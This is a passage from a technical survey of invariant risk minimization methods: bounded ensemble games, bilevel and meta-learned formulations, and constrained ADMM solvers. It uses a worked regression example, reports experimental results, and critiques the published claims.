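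When the signs agree, ERM's coefficient on such a feature lies between the two least-squares values, so it can't be smaller in size than the one the game selects. *Linear Regression Games* proves a corresponding theorem for models with confounders but no effects of the label, provided that the confounders leave the spurious features uncorrelated with one another. The equilibrium is then closer than ERM to the predictor that uses only the causes, except at isolated weightings of the two environments in the pooled data. If every spurious coefficient changes sign between the environments, the equilibrium is exactly that predictor. This result needs only two environments, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for IRM needs more environments as the number of features grows.

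However, requiring a spurious feature's coefficient to change sign between environments is a strong condition. In Colored MNIST, colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments, so a linear version of that problem would keep the weaker of the two environments' coefficients on colour.

The formula tolerates sampling error. The equilibrium varies continuously with the two least-squares solutions, so small errors in the estimates shift it only slightly. The exact invariance constraint doesn't have this property. In the first section, a discrepancy of 0.01 between two estimated slopes removed every solution near the right one.

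### Reaching the equilibrium

The training procedure is best-response dynamics with exact moves. It starts from zero and continues until neither head changes. Each move is a least-squares problem with limits on the coefficients, which is convex and easy to solve. The paper proves that the procedure ends at the equilibrium under the assumptions of the formula.

The heads start off as they did in the unbounded game. In every round, their coefficients on a disputed feature move further apart by the gap between the two least-squares values. Here, though, one head eventually reaches its limit, the other makes a last adjustment, and the movement stops. The paper bounds the number of minimizations by

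$$\frac{2\,w^{\sup}}{\Delta_{\min}},\qquad \Delta_{\min}=\min_{i:\,w^*_{1i}\neq w^*_{2i}}\bigl|w^*_{1i}-w^*_{2i}\bigr|.$$

The quantity $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap among the features on which the environments disagree. The feature with coefficients 0.3 and 0.8 has a gap of 0.5, so the bound is eight minimizations. A direct count gives nine, because the published bound leaves out the last adjustment. A small gap makes the search much longer, and a gap of 0.01 raises the bound to 400. Even a genuine cause will have a small gap in a finite sample, because its estimated coefficients will differ slightly between the two environments.

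The guarantee is weaker when the disputed features are correlated. An appendix shows that a related gradient method still converges if the features have the same covariance matrix in both environments. The running example does not meet this condition, because the variances of both inputs change between environments.

### Experiments in two and ten dimensions

The paper's small experiment has one cause and one effect of the label, with the same noise scales as the running example. The correct coefficients are (1, 0), and the error is the squared distance from them.

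| Method | Coefficients | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded game, $w^{\sup}=2$ | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.005 |
| Bounded game, $w^{\sup}=5$ | (0.95, 0.04) | 0.005 |
| IRMv1 | (0.63, 0.44) | 0.33 |
| Unbounded game | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| ERM | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |

The unbounded game ends at the ERM solution, as predicted in the previous section for training with small gradient steps. Two variants that penalize large coefficients without bounding them do only slightly better, with errors of 0.83 and 0.87. In the bounded game, the two heads' coefficients on the effect end at or near opposite limits and almost cancel. With the larger bound, the game reaches nearly the same solution but takes more steps.

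The comparison with IRMv1 is less clear. The researchers had only two environments, so they tuned IRMv1 on held-out data from those same environments, which favours predictors that use the spurious feature. With the exact risks in the first section, IRMv1 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ put a weight of only about 0.08 on the effect, so the 0.44 here probably reflects the choice of $\lambda$ more than the limits of the method. Still, the bounded game has a practical advantage because its one setting matters so little.

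The larger experiment has five causes, each with a correct coefficient of 1, and five spurious features. Either the label noise or the noise in the spurious features changes between the environments, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. Each case appears with and without hidden confounders. The comparison includes invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for a set of features whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. The table gives the mean error over ten trials. A predictor with all coefficients at zero would have an error of 5.

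| Noise that varies | Confounders | ERM, 1,000 samples | IRMv1, 1,000 | ICP, 1,000 | Bounded game, 1,000 | Bounded game, 250 | Bounded game, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | No | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 | 3.52 | 6.14 |
| Label | Yes | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 3.27 | 8.03 |
| Spurious features | No | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 1.11 | 7.96 |
| Spurious features | Yes | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 9.31 |

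With 500 or more samples, the bounded game has the lowest error in three of the four settings and comes second to ICP in the fourth. ICP is nearly perfect there because the label noise is constant and there are no confounders. When the label noise varies, even the correct set of causes leaves errors with different distributions, so ICP rejects it.

With 20 samples, the bounded game is the worst method in every setting, and worse than predicting zero. The main reason may be too little training rather than too little data. The researchers trained for 200 passes through the data in batches of 128, so a small sample also meant few gradient steps. In the last two settings, the error doesn't fall between 20 and 100 samples, and at 250 it almost equals ERM's (1.11 against 1.12, and 1.23 against 1.22). One would expect this if the ensemble had reached the ERM solution while the heads were still moving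 apart inside their bounds. Longer training might have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of short training from that of little data.

### The running example

The explicit formula does not apply to the regression from the first section, because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and is correlated with $X_1$. The formula would give the smaller of each pair of coefficients, (0.20, 0.04), which is not an equilibrium because both environments could lower their risk by raising the coefficient on $X_1$.

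The true equilibrium follows from the derivatives of the risk. For an ensemble $(a, b)$, they are

$$\frac{\partial R_s}{\partial a}=-2s(1-a-b),\qquad \frac{\partial R_s}{\partial b}=-2s(1-a-b)-2s(1-b)+2b.$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ has the same sign in both environments, so if $a+b$ were not 1, both players would move $a$ in the same direction. With a bound of 2, they would pass the point where $a+b=1$ before both reached their limits. Every equilibrium therefore has $a+b=1$, and only $b$ remains to be determined. Along this line, the optimum is $b=0.04$ for environment 1 and $b=0.80$ for environment 2. The equilibrium takes the smaller value, as it does for a single uncorrelated feature, so it is (0.96, 0.04), environment 1's own least-squares solution. Environment 2's derivative with respect to $b$ is about −7.6 at this point, but its coefficient is already at the limit.

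Exact best responses do reach this equilibrium, although the convergence theorem does not cover the case. With $w^{\sup}=2$, the moves are as follows.

| Move | Head 1 | Head 2 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (0.96, 0.04) | (0, 0) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| Player 2 | (0.96, 0.04) | (−0.76, 0.76) | (0.20, 0.80) |
| Player 1 | (1.72, −0.72) | (−0.76, 0.76) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| Player 2 | (1.72, −0.72) | (−1.52, 1.52) | (0.20, 0.80) |
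| Player 1 | (2.00, −1.47) | (−1.52, 1.52) | (0.48, 0.06) |
| Player 2 | (2.00, −1.47) | (−1.53, 2.00) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Player 1 | (2.00, −1.94) | (−1.53, 2.00) | (0.47, 0.06) |
| Player 2 | (2.00, −1.94) | (−1.06, 2.00) | (0.94, 0.06) |
| Limit | (2.00, −1.96) | (−1.04, 2.00) | (0.96, 0.04) |

The first four moves repeat the oscillation of the unbounded game. Head 1 then reaches its limit on $X_1$, head 2 reaches its limit on $X_2$, and the ensemble stops changing.

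As with the stopping rule in the previous section, the result looks good only because $X_2$ is nearly useless in environment 1. If $s$ is 1 there instead of 0.04, that environment's optimum and the equilibrium are both (0.5, 0.5). ERM gives (0.29, 0.71), while the exact IRM solution is still (1, 0). The next table adds the variances of 10 and 20 from the original IRM paper, and the risk when $X_2$ reverses its sign at $s=4$. In that test, the exact solution again has a risk of 4.0 and the zero predictor has 8.0.

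| Training values of $s$ | ERM | Risk, $X_2$ reversed | Bounded game | Risk, $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 4 | (0.33, 0.67) | 18.7 | (0.96, 0.04) | 4.3 |
| 1 and 4 | (0.29, 0.71) | 20.4 | (0.50, 0.50) | 13.3 |
| 10 and 20 | (0.06, 0.94) | 30.0 | (0.09, 0.91) | 28.6 |

In this regression, bounding the heads gives the game an equilibrium that depends less on the spurious feature than ERM does, but the equilibrium is still not invariant. With two environments, it is the ordinary least squares predictor for the environment where the spurious feature is least useful. The game selects that environment automatically, which is somewhat useful, but it can do no better than least squares on the best training environment.

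### More than two environments

More environments help an exact IRM solver because each adds a constraint that spurious features must satisfy. The bounded game doesn't benefit in the same way. An appendix to *Linear Regression Games* shows that, with an odd number of environments, the equilibrium coefficient on a disputed feature is the median of the environments' least-squares coefficients. With an even number, the rule for two environments applies to the two middle coefficients.

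Adding a third environment can therefore make the result worse. In the running example, adding an environment with $s=1$ to those with $s=0.04$ and $s=4$ moves the equilibrium from (0.96, 0.04) to (0.5, 0.5), while the exact solution stays at (1, 0).

The paper also claims that its comparison with ERM extends to any number of environments, but this fails in a small example with three. Suppose the environments have equal weight, and a single spurious feature has the same variance in each, with least-squares coefficients of −0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The bounded game gives the feature the median coefficient, 0.6, and ERM gives it the average, 0.3. ERM is then closer to the correct value of zero, even though the coefficients differ in sign.

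### A later use in explaining predictions

The cautious rule suits a different task, explaining a single prediction of a model whose inner workings are hidden. LIME, the method that Gupta and colleagues used to inspect their game, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the hidden model's outputs. The coefficients serve as the explanation, but they can change sharply between similar inputs. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) resample the perturbed inputs to create several artificial environments and play the bounded game between them, with an extra constraint that limits the number of features. A feature whose influence changes sign between two environments gets a coefficient of zero. For explanations, this is intended, because advice based on such a feature could be the opposite for two nearly identical people. Perturbing each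 feature independently also satisfies the assumption that features are uncorrelated.

On a dataset of iris flowers, the explanations of neighbouring examples differed by 0.319 on average with LIME and by 0.044 with the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues. Across five datasets and several measures, they report that their method did better than the alternatives in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five. More stable explanations can be less accurate. On Fashion MNIST with realistic perturbations, the method's explanations missed the model's output by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.001 for a variant of LIME.

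They also varied the bound for one iris example. The coefficients stayed the same as the bound fell from 0.329, the largest coefficient in either environment, to 0.165, and shrank smoothly below that. This is consistent with a direct calculation for two environments whose least-squares coefficients have the same sign. The two heads can split a coefficient between them, so the coefficient starts to shrink only when the bound is less than half the smaller least-squares value.

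## Differentiating through the classifier's own training

In the games of the last two sections, the representation either stays fixed or is updated as if the heads were constant. In bilevel methods, an inner problem determines the head for each representation, and the update to the representation accounts for how the head will change in response.

### The implicit gradient

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the representation, and suppose that an inner loss $g(\theta,w)$ has exactly one minimizing head, $w^*(\theta)$. The outer loss $F$ depends on $\theta$ both directly and through the head, so the chain rule gives

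$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta F+\Bigl(\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_w F .$$

V-IRM, the game with a learned representation, uses only the first term. The second needs the matrix $dw^*/d\theta$, which describes how the best head moves when the representation changes. There is usually no formula for $w^*$ to differentiate, but its optimality condition $\nabla_w g(\theta,w^*(\theta))=0$ holds for every $\theta$. Differentiating that condition and solving for the unknown matrix gives

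$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\bigl(\nabla^2_{ww}g\bigr)^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}g .$$

Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023) call this the *implicit gradient* in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*. The matrix to invert is the Hessian of the inner loss, which measures the loss's curvature with respect to the head's parameters.

In the regression from the first section, suppose the representation outputs the single feature $X_1+tX_2$, with $t=1$. The best coefficient on this feature is 0.10 in environment 1 and 0.57 in environment 2. By the formula, a small increase in $t$ lowers the first coefficient at a rate of 0.12 per unit of $t$ and the second at a rate of 0.33. An algorithm can therefore approximate the new coefficients without refitting them.

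The second term of the chain rule is zero when the inner and outer losses are the same function, because the optimal head then has $\nabla_wF=0$ and its movement has no first-order effect on the outer loss. This happens when a single head and the representation both minimize the summed risk. Differentiating through the head then doesn't change the gradient, and the method is ERM.

Inverting the Hessian takes little computation for a linear head with a few hundred coefficients, but a lot for a head with several layers. The survey by Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues lists four approximations. The conjugate gradient method, which takes the most computation of the four, becomes slow when the inner loss is nearly flat in some direction. The method that takes the least replaces the Hessian with a constant multiple of the identity. That would be a poor approximation in the example, where the curvature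 is 2.4 in environment 1 and 42 in environment 2.

The formula fails when the Hessian is singular, which happens if two features are identical or one is always zero. Many heads may then be equally good, and $w^*(\theta)$ is no longer a function.

The usual fix is to add a small penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the inner loss, which makes the solution unique. But in the IRM regression with $X_1$ as the only feature, the penalty changes the best head from 1 to $2s/(2s+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.01$, this is 0.89 in environment 1 and 1.00 in environment 2, so the correct representation no longer satisfies the invariance constraint.

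### Unrolling a few training steps

*Unrolling* avoids the inverse. An algorithm trains the head for $K$ gradient steps of size $\beta$, then differentiates through those steps as if they were extra layers of the network. If $Z_k$ is the derivative of the head after $k$ steps, and the starting head does not depend on $\theta$, then $Z_0=0$ and

$$Z_k=\bigl(I-\beta\nabla^2_{ww}g\bigr)Z_{k-1}-\beta\nabla^2_{w\theta}g,$$

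with the second derivatives taken at the head before step $k$. (The survey's written-out formula for $K=2$ omits a term, so this recursion is the safer guide.) After one step, the result is just $-\beta\nabla^2_{w\theta}g$. The inverse Hessian has disappeared, and a small step size has taken its place.

More steps recover more of the missing part. If the head starts at its optimum, $K$ steps recover a fraction $1-(1-\beta h)^K$ of the implicit gradient along a direction with curvature $h$. The table below gives this fraction for the feature $X_1+X_2$ at a step size of 0.002.

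| Inner steps | Environment 1 ($h=2.4$) | Environment 2 ($h=42$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 58% |
| 50 | 21% | 99% |
| 500 | 91% | 100% |

Stopping early therefore both shrinks the gradient and distorts it, because the environment with the flatter risk contributes much less than it should. A larger step size helps only up to a point, since the inner training diverges once $\beta h$ exceeds 2.

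Differentiating backwards through the training takes more memory with each step, because it requires storing every intermediate head. Differentiating forwards avoids this storage but carries along a matrix with one row for each parameter of the head and one column for each parameter of the representation, which is impractical for a large network. Unrolling still runs when the inner problem has many solutions, because it follows whichever one the training approaches, but the answer then depends on the starting head.

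### BLOC-IRM and the average of the heads

Zhang and colleagues apply these tools to IRM in a method called BLOC-IRM, short for bilevel optimization with consensus. They start from the ensemble game, whose players each keep a separate head, and ask how to obtain one invariant predictor from it. Their first formulation has three steps:

1. For the current representation, fit one head $w^e(\theta)$ per environment, each on its own environment's risk alone.
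2. Average the heads to get $\bar w(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_e w^e(\theta)$, where $N$ is the number of environments.
3. Update the representation to lower the summed risk of $\bar w(\theta)$, differentiating through the average and through the fitting of each head.

This is much easier to handle than the IRM constraint. The inner problems are separate, so each can have a solution even if the environments disagree, and the derivative of the average is the average of the derivatives. But the formulation is easier only because it no longer requires the environments to agree.

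In the regression, if the representation keeps both inputs, the two fitted heads are (0.96, 0.04) and (0.20, 0.80), and their average is (0.58, 0.42). That average is optimal in neither environment. Its risk is 0.19 in environment 1, where the minimum is 0.04, and 1.52 in environment 2, where the minimum is 0.80. With $X_1$ alone, both heads equal 1, and so does their average, which makes it an invariant predictor. Minimizing the outer objective nevertheless keeps both inputs, because the average training risk is then 0.86 instead of 2.02. When $X_2$ reverses its sign at $s=4$, the averaged predictor has a risk of 11.0, compared with 18.7 for ERM and 4.0 for the invariant predictor.

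Averaging the fitted heads can fail even when a common solution exists. Suppose the second feature is always zero in environment 1, the first is always zero in environment 2, and the head (1, 1) is optimal in both. If training starts from zero, the coefficient on the always-zero feature stays at zero, so the fitted heads are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which makes every prediction half that of the optimal head.

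Zhang and colleagues recognized that the averaged head need not be optimal anywhere. On Colored MNIST, they plotted the squared gradient of each environment's risk at the averaged head, and it stayed high throughout training in both environments. Their remedy is to add that quantity to the outer objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e}\Bigl[R^e(\bar w(\theta)\circ\Phi_\theta)+\gamma\,\bigl\|\nabla_w R^e(\bar w(\theta)\circ\Phi_\theta)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

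With the penalty, the curves quickly fall towards zero. The penalty weight $\gamma$ is $10^6$, the same as in the runs of IRMv1 and IRMv0.

### Whether this still avoids the penalty

The added term is the IRMv0 penalty, so BLOC-IRM only partly avoids it. BLOC-IRM sets the head by solving the inner problems and adjusts only the representation to reduce the penalty, while IRMv0 can adjust both. This difference could matter for heads with several layers, where a point with zero gradient may be a saddle point instead of a minimum, because fitting the heads to the risk pushes them towards minima. For a linear head with a convex loss, a zero gradient already guarantees optimality, so the two methods accept the same predictors as invariant.

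The penalty is also the only term that enforces agreement. With both inputs kept in the regression, the squared gradients at the averaged head add up to 15.1, which gives a weighted penalty of about 15 million. With $X_1$ alone the penalty is zero, so the correct representation has a much lower objective value.

That margin depends on the scale of the features, however. The first section described how shrinking the features and enlarging the head can artificially lower the IRMv0 penalty. An exact inner solver would enlarge the head automatically. If the representation multiplies both inputs by 0.0001, each refitted head grows by a factor of 10,000 and the predictions stay the same, but the squared gradients shrink by a factor of $10^8$. The penalty is then 0.15 and the objective 1.87, compared with 4.04 for $X_1$ at its normal scale. The exact solution to the BLOC-IRM problem is therefore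 not the IRM solution unless something limits the scale of the features or the head. In practice, incomplete inner training may offer some protection, because a head that moves slowly can't grow fast enough to compensate for the smaller features.

The falling curves on Colored MNIST confirm that training reduced the penalty, but the same caution applies to them, because how strongly a small gradient suggests near-optimality depends on the scale of the features.

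### What the published algorithm computes

The experiments do not fit a head to each environment in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues use $K=1$ throughout, so each head takes a single gradient step before the averaging. The pseudocode then resets every head to the average. From the second iteration on, all the heads start from the same point, and with plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ the average moves by

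$$\bar w_{t+1}=\bar w_t-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_e\nabla_w R^e(\bar w_t\circ\Phi_t).$$

This update takes one gradient step for a shared head on the mean risk of all environments. It therefore minimizes an aggregated loss, as ERM does, although Yoshida and Slavakis stress that the lower level of IRM does not.

The difference affects where the head ends up. For a fixed representation that keeps both inputs of the regression, repeated updates of this kind lead to the pooled solution (0.33, 0.67) rather than the average of the two optima. Taking more inner steps moves the result from the pooled solution towards the average. With the single feature $X_1+X_2$ and a step size of 0.002, the shared head settles at 0.55 when $K=1$ and at 0.49 when $K=50$. It reaches the true average, 0.34, only when the heads train to completion between resets.

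How far BLOC-IRM departs from IRMv0 then depends on what the representation step differentiates, which the paper describes in two ways. The main text and appendix describe unrolling, with PyTorch keeping the required record of computations. The pseudocode instead differentiates the objective with respect to $\theta$ and inserts the new head. Read literally, this treats the head as a constant. In that case, BLOC-IRM is an alternating form of IRMv0 in which the head takes gradient steps on the risk alone and the representation takes them on the risk plus the penalty.

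If the derivative passes through the head's step, it adds a term roughly equal in size to the penalty's direct effect multiplied by the learning rate and the curvature of the risk. The learning rate on Colored MNIST was 0.002, so the algorithm stays close to the alternating version unless the curvature is high. The part of the extra term that comes from the plain risk also shrinks as the shared head approaches the pooled optimum, where the environments' gradients cancel.

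Each head also has its own optimizer, which was Adam on Colored MNIST. Adam divides each coefficient's step by the recent size of that coefficient's gradient, so the steps are similar in length whether an environment's gradients are large or small. The average of two Adam steps is therefore not a step on the mean risk. At (0.58, 0.42) in the regression, the gradients for the coefficient on $X_2$ are 0.79 in environment 1 and −3.81 in environment 2. Plain averaging would raise the coefficient, because the negative gradient is larger in magnitude. If the gradients were steady, two Adam steps would have opposite signs and nearly equal lengths, so the coefficient would hardly move. It could stop almost anywhere between 0.04 and 0.80, the two environments' optima.

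Using Adam also weakens the case that differentiating through the step matters. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues explain in their survey that an inner step that uses only the sign of the gradient has zero derivative almost everywhere, and Adam's first step is very nearly such a step. PyTorch's built-in optimizers also don't record their own updates for differentiation by default, so retaining the computation graph for the loss isn't enough to differentiate through the step. It is worth checking how the released code handles the update before crediting the results to bilevel optimization.

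### The ablation and the failure case

On Colored MNIST, BLOC-IRM averages 69.5 percent accuracy over nineteen colour-flip rates. In the same study it also has the highest average on six other datasets, which a later section discusses. Zhang and colleagues test the mechanism more directly with an ablation that keeps the averaged head but changes the penalty. The table compares these results with those of the corresponding ordinary methods, which use the same penalties without the averaged head. All values are percentages, and every method used small batches.

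| Penalty | Accuracy, ordinary method | Accuracy, averaged head | Accuracy gap, ordinary method | Accuracy gap, averaged head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient, full head (IRMv0) | 68.4 | 69.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Squared gradient, scalar head (IRMv1) | 68.3 | 67.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Variance of the risks (REx) | 68.4 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Variance of the gradients (Fishr) | 68.7 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 7.1 |

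The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and worst accuracy over the test environments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full stationarity penalty works best because the other penalties do not guarantee that the averaged head is optimal. Compared with the ordinary methods, the averaged head improves accuracy by about one point with the full penalty but lowers it with each of the other three, by nearly six points for REx. Differentiating through the heads evidently does not produce invariance by itself. The penalties may have needed different weights in the new setting, which could explain part of the drops in accuracy.

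The gain over IRMv0 is larger on two harder datasets, at 3.6 points on Colored Object, where colour is the spurious feature in pictures of objects, and 3.5 points on CIFAR-MNIST, which pairs photographs with misleading digits. So the change to the head's training seems to help there. The ablation can't show which part of the change is responsible, because BLOC-IRM differs from IRMv0 in the order of the updates, in the separate optimizers, in keeping the penalty away from the head, and in any differentiation through the head. A run with the head treated as a constant would isolate the effect of differentiating through it, and so would a run with $K=10$ or $K=50$.

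The other informative experiment uses the setting from the first section, with 10 percent label noise, where Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 does worse than ERM. Zhang and colleagues report the following results.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.1% | 13.8 points |
| IRMv1 | 76.9% | 27.7 points |
| BLOC-IRM | 84.2% | 11.0 points |

BLOC-IRM avoids the failure of IRMv1 but does not find the IRM solution. That solution uses only the digit, and would give up to 90 percent accuracy at every flip rate and a gap near zero. The 11-point gap means the network still uses colour. Zhang and colleagues say that the advantage over ERM is not strong enough, and that fixing IRMv1's failure was not their main aim.

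The comparison also omits IRMv0, which lacks the scalar head that causes the failure. The improvement over IRMv1 may therefore come from the full head alone rather than from the bilevel structure.

### Adapting on one environment and testing on another

An earlier method takes its two-level structure from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, take a gradient step on one environment and measure the updated network's loss on the others. They then update the original parameters to reduce that loss, differentiating through the first step. If the network adapts to the first environment by using a spurious feature, it will do badly on environments where that feature relates to the label differently, and the second update corrects for this.

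Bae and colleagues present this as solving the bilevel problem of IRM without simplification, but the inner step differs from IRM's inner problem in two ways. It changes all the parameters, not just the head, and it is one step instead of a minimization. For two environments and a small inner step $\alpha$, the outer objective is approximately

$$R^1+R^2-2\alpha\,\nabla R^1\cdot\nabla R^2 .$$

The last term favors parameters for which the two gradients point in the same direction, so it penalizes the ERM solution, where they point in opposite directions. But IRM requires each environment's gradient with respect to the head to be zero, and two aligned gradients can both be far from zero.

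This method also relies on a penalty, the standard deviation of the losses after adaptation, which Bae and colleagues add with a small weight to stabilize training. They stop training when the validation losses of the training environments are similar enough. Equal losses are a reasonable target on Colored MNIST, where the label noise is the same in every environment. In the regression, the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.04 in one environment and 4.00 in the other, so both the penalty and the stopping rule would disfavor it. On Colored MNIST, the method reaches about 70 percent accuracy at a flip rate of 90 percent. Bae and colleagues also found that ignoring the second derivatives worsened the results, which is better evidence for differentiating through the inner step than BLOC-IRM's experiments provide.

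### Comparing heads or comparing risks

A method can also penalize differences between the heads instead of averaging them. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for medical data. Its training objective includes the squared distance between the optimal linear heads of every pair of environments. The heads are fitted on frozen features, so this penalty can influence the representation only if the gradient passes through the fitting.

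The distance between heads is an unreliable measure of invariance. Suppose that the representation in the regression outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and training reduces $c$ to remove the spurious feature. The heads' coefficients on that feature grow as $1/c$ to compensate. The squared distance between the heads is 1.16 at $c=1$ and 58.6 at $c=0.1$. It keeps rising as $c$ shrinks, then drops to zero when $c$ reaches zero. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore increase $c$ instead of reducing it.

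Comparing risks avoids the problem of scale. A head is optimal in environment $e$ exactly when its risk equals the lowest risk that any head can reach there, so the invariance constraint is equivalent to

$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)-\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\le 0\quad\text{for every } e .$$

The survey by Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues calls the minimum the *value function* of the inner problem. Rescaling the features leaves both terms unchanged, so for the averaged head (0.58, 0.42) the differences are 0.15 in environment 1 and 0.72 in environment 2 in any units. The value function is also easier to differentiate than the head, because small changes to the head have no first-order effect on the risk at its minimum. An algorithm needs a well-trained head for each environment, but no inverse Hessian or unrolling. The approach also works when the inner problem has many solutions.

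The survey adds that value-function methods had not become popular in machine learning by 2023, mainly because they could not handle large problems trained on random batches. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) have since made progress on a related problem in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, where they train models to do well on the group of examples with the highest loss. They fit the linear head on training data as an inner problem, and choose the representation to minimize the worst group's loss on held-out data. They replace the inner optimality condition with a penalty on the gap between two value functions, and train with a method designed for random batches.

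Their inner problem covers all the groups at once and includes a penalty on large heads, so it always has a solution. IRM would need a separate value function for each environment and a shared head that meets all the conditions. Turning those conditions into a penalty would also bring back IRMv1's relaxation error, since any finite penalty would leave some weight on $X_2$ in the regression.

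## Imposing the gradient conditions as hard constraints

A constrained solver works with equations, but the invariance constraint contains a minimization for every environment. The standard conversion replaces each minimization with stationarity, a zero gradient with respect to the head. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the IRM problem this way:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_w R^e(w\circ\Phi)=0\ \text{ for every } e.$$

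IRMv0 penalizes the same gradients, whereas here they must be exactly zero.

### When a zero gradient is enough

Alesiani and colleagues call this problem equivalent to the original one. That is true if the risk is convex in the head and the head can take any value. A linear head trained with squared error or cross-entropy meets both conditions.

Without convexity, a point with zero gradient can also be a saddle point or a maximum. Suppose the representation in the regression outputs only $X_1$, and a two-layer head multiplies it first by $u$ and then by $v$. The risk is $s(1-uv)^2+s$. At $u=v=0$, both derivatives are zero in every environment, yet raising $u$ and $v$ together lowers the risk.

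Limits on the head cause the opposite problem. If the coefficient on $X_1$ cannot exceed 0.5, the best head is 0.5 in both environments and the original constraint holds. The gradient there is $-s$, so this head wrongly fails the equation. The more general Karush-Kuhn-Tucker optimality conditions include extra terms to handle such limits.

### Multipliers instead of a large weight

Let $f$ be the summed risk and $c_e$ the gradient in environment $e$. A penalty method minimizes $f+\mu\sum_e c_e^2$ and satisfies the constraints only as $\mu$ goes to infinity. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, note that this makes training unstable and slow. They also use the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which adds a multiplier $\lambda_e$ for each constraint:

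$$\min\ f+\sum_e\lambda_e c_e+\mu\sum_e c_e^2,\qquad\text{then}\quad \lambda_e\leftarrow\lambda_e+2\mu c_e .$$

The multipliers start at zero and accumulate the remaining violations, while $\mu$ can stay moderate.

A one-variable problem shows the difference. If we minimize $(x-1)^2$ subject to $x=0$ using a penalty with $\mu=10$, we get $x=1/11$, or about 0.09. The first round of the augmented Lagrangian method gives the same value, but each later round divides the error by 11, so the error is about 0.0008 after the third. A penalty alone would need $\mu=1{,}330$ for the same accuracy. The multiplier approaches 2, which cancels the slope of the objective at $x=0$.

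But no finite multiplier can do this in the scalar-head regression from the first section. The two constraints were $b^2=s[\dots]$, with the same bracket in both environments. Dividing each by its $s$ and subtracting one from the other leaves $b^2=0$, up to a constant factor. The slope of $b^2$ is zero at $b=0$, while the summed risk falls at a rate of 8.08 as $b$ increases from zero. Environment 1's multiplier has to reach about 200 to bring $b$ down to 0.01, and about 2,000 to bring it down to 0.001. With a fixed $\mu$, each tenfold reduction in $b$ takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds.

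A full head avoids this degeneracy. If the representation outputs $X_1$ and $qX_2$ and the head has a coefficient for each, the second condition is $q\,\partial R^e/\partial b=0$. Its derivative in $q$ is nonzero at the invariant solution, so finite multipliers exist. But IRMv0's rescaling problem remains, so a solver that stops at a fixed tolerance could accept the ERM predictor.

### ADMM with one head per environment

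Alesiani and colleagues solve their version with the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts and uses multipliers to make the parts agree. Each environment has its own copy $w_e$ of the shared head $w$, and two running totals, $u_e$ and $v_e$, serve as rescaled multipliers. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of $R^e$ with respect to the head at $w_e$. One round has four updates:

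1. $w_e\leftarrow$ the head that minimizes the environment's own risk plus two penalties, $\tfrac{\rho_0}{2}\|u_e+(w_e-w)\|^2$ for disagreeing with the shared head and $\tfrac{\rho_1}{2}\|v_e+g_e\|^2$ for a nonzero gradient
2. $w\leftarrow$ the average of $w_e+u_e$ over the environments
3. $u_e\leftarrow u_e+w_e-w$
4. $v_e\leftarrow v_e+g_e$

The total $u_e$ accumulates the disagreement between the copy and the shared head, and $v_e$ accumulates the gradient that should be zero. In practice, the first update uses a gradient step instead of exact minimization.

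An outer loop updates the representation, but only to lower the summed risk. V-IRM had the same weakness. If the representation in the regression keeps both inputs, no shared head can satisfy the conditions. The representation has to change, but the outer loop does not use the violation to update it. Alesiani and colleagues acknowledge that ADMM has no general convergence guarantee for this problem. The rates they cite apply to convex functions.

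The experiments concern environments that arrive one after another, as when hospitals contribute data in turn. The sequential algorithm therefore imposes the gradient condition on one environment at a time. Earlier environments influence the algorithm through the previous head and through a Bayesian probability distribution over the weights, which the next section explains.

The main test is Colored MNIST with its usual label noise and range of colour-flip rates, but with even and odd digits as the classes. Each method trains on 1,000 images from each of two environments. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, over five runs, as reported in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*.

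| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM, Bayesian | 71.3 ± 4.2 | 29.6 ± 3.3 |
| IRMv1 penalty, Bayesian | 51.4 ± 3.4 | 46.0 ± 2.1 |
| Ensemble game, Bayesian | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 27.9 ± 8.5 |
| Variational continual learning | 89.3 ± 0.6 | 24.9 ± 1.9 |
| ERM | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 12.7 ± 2.7 |
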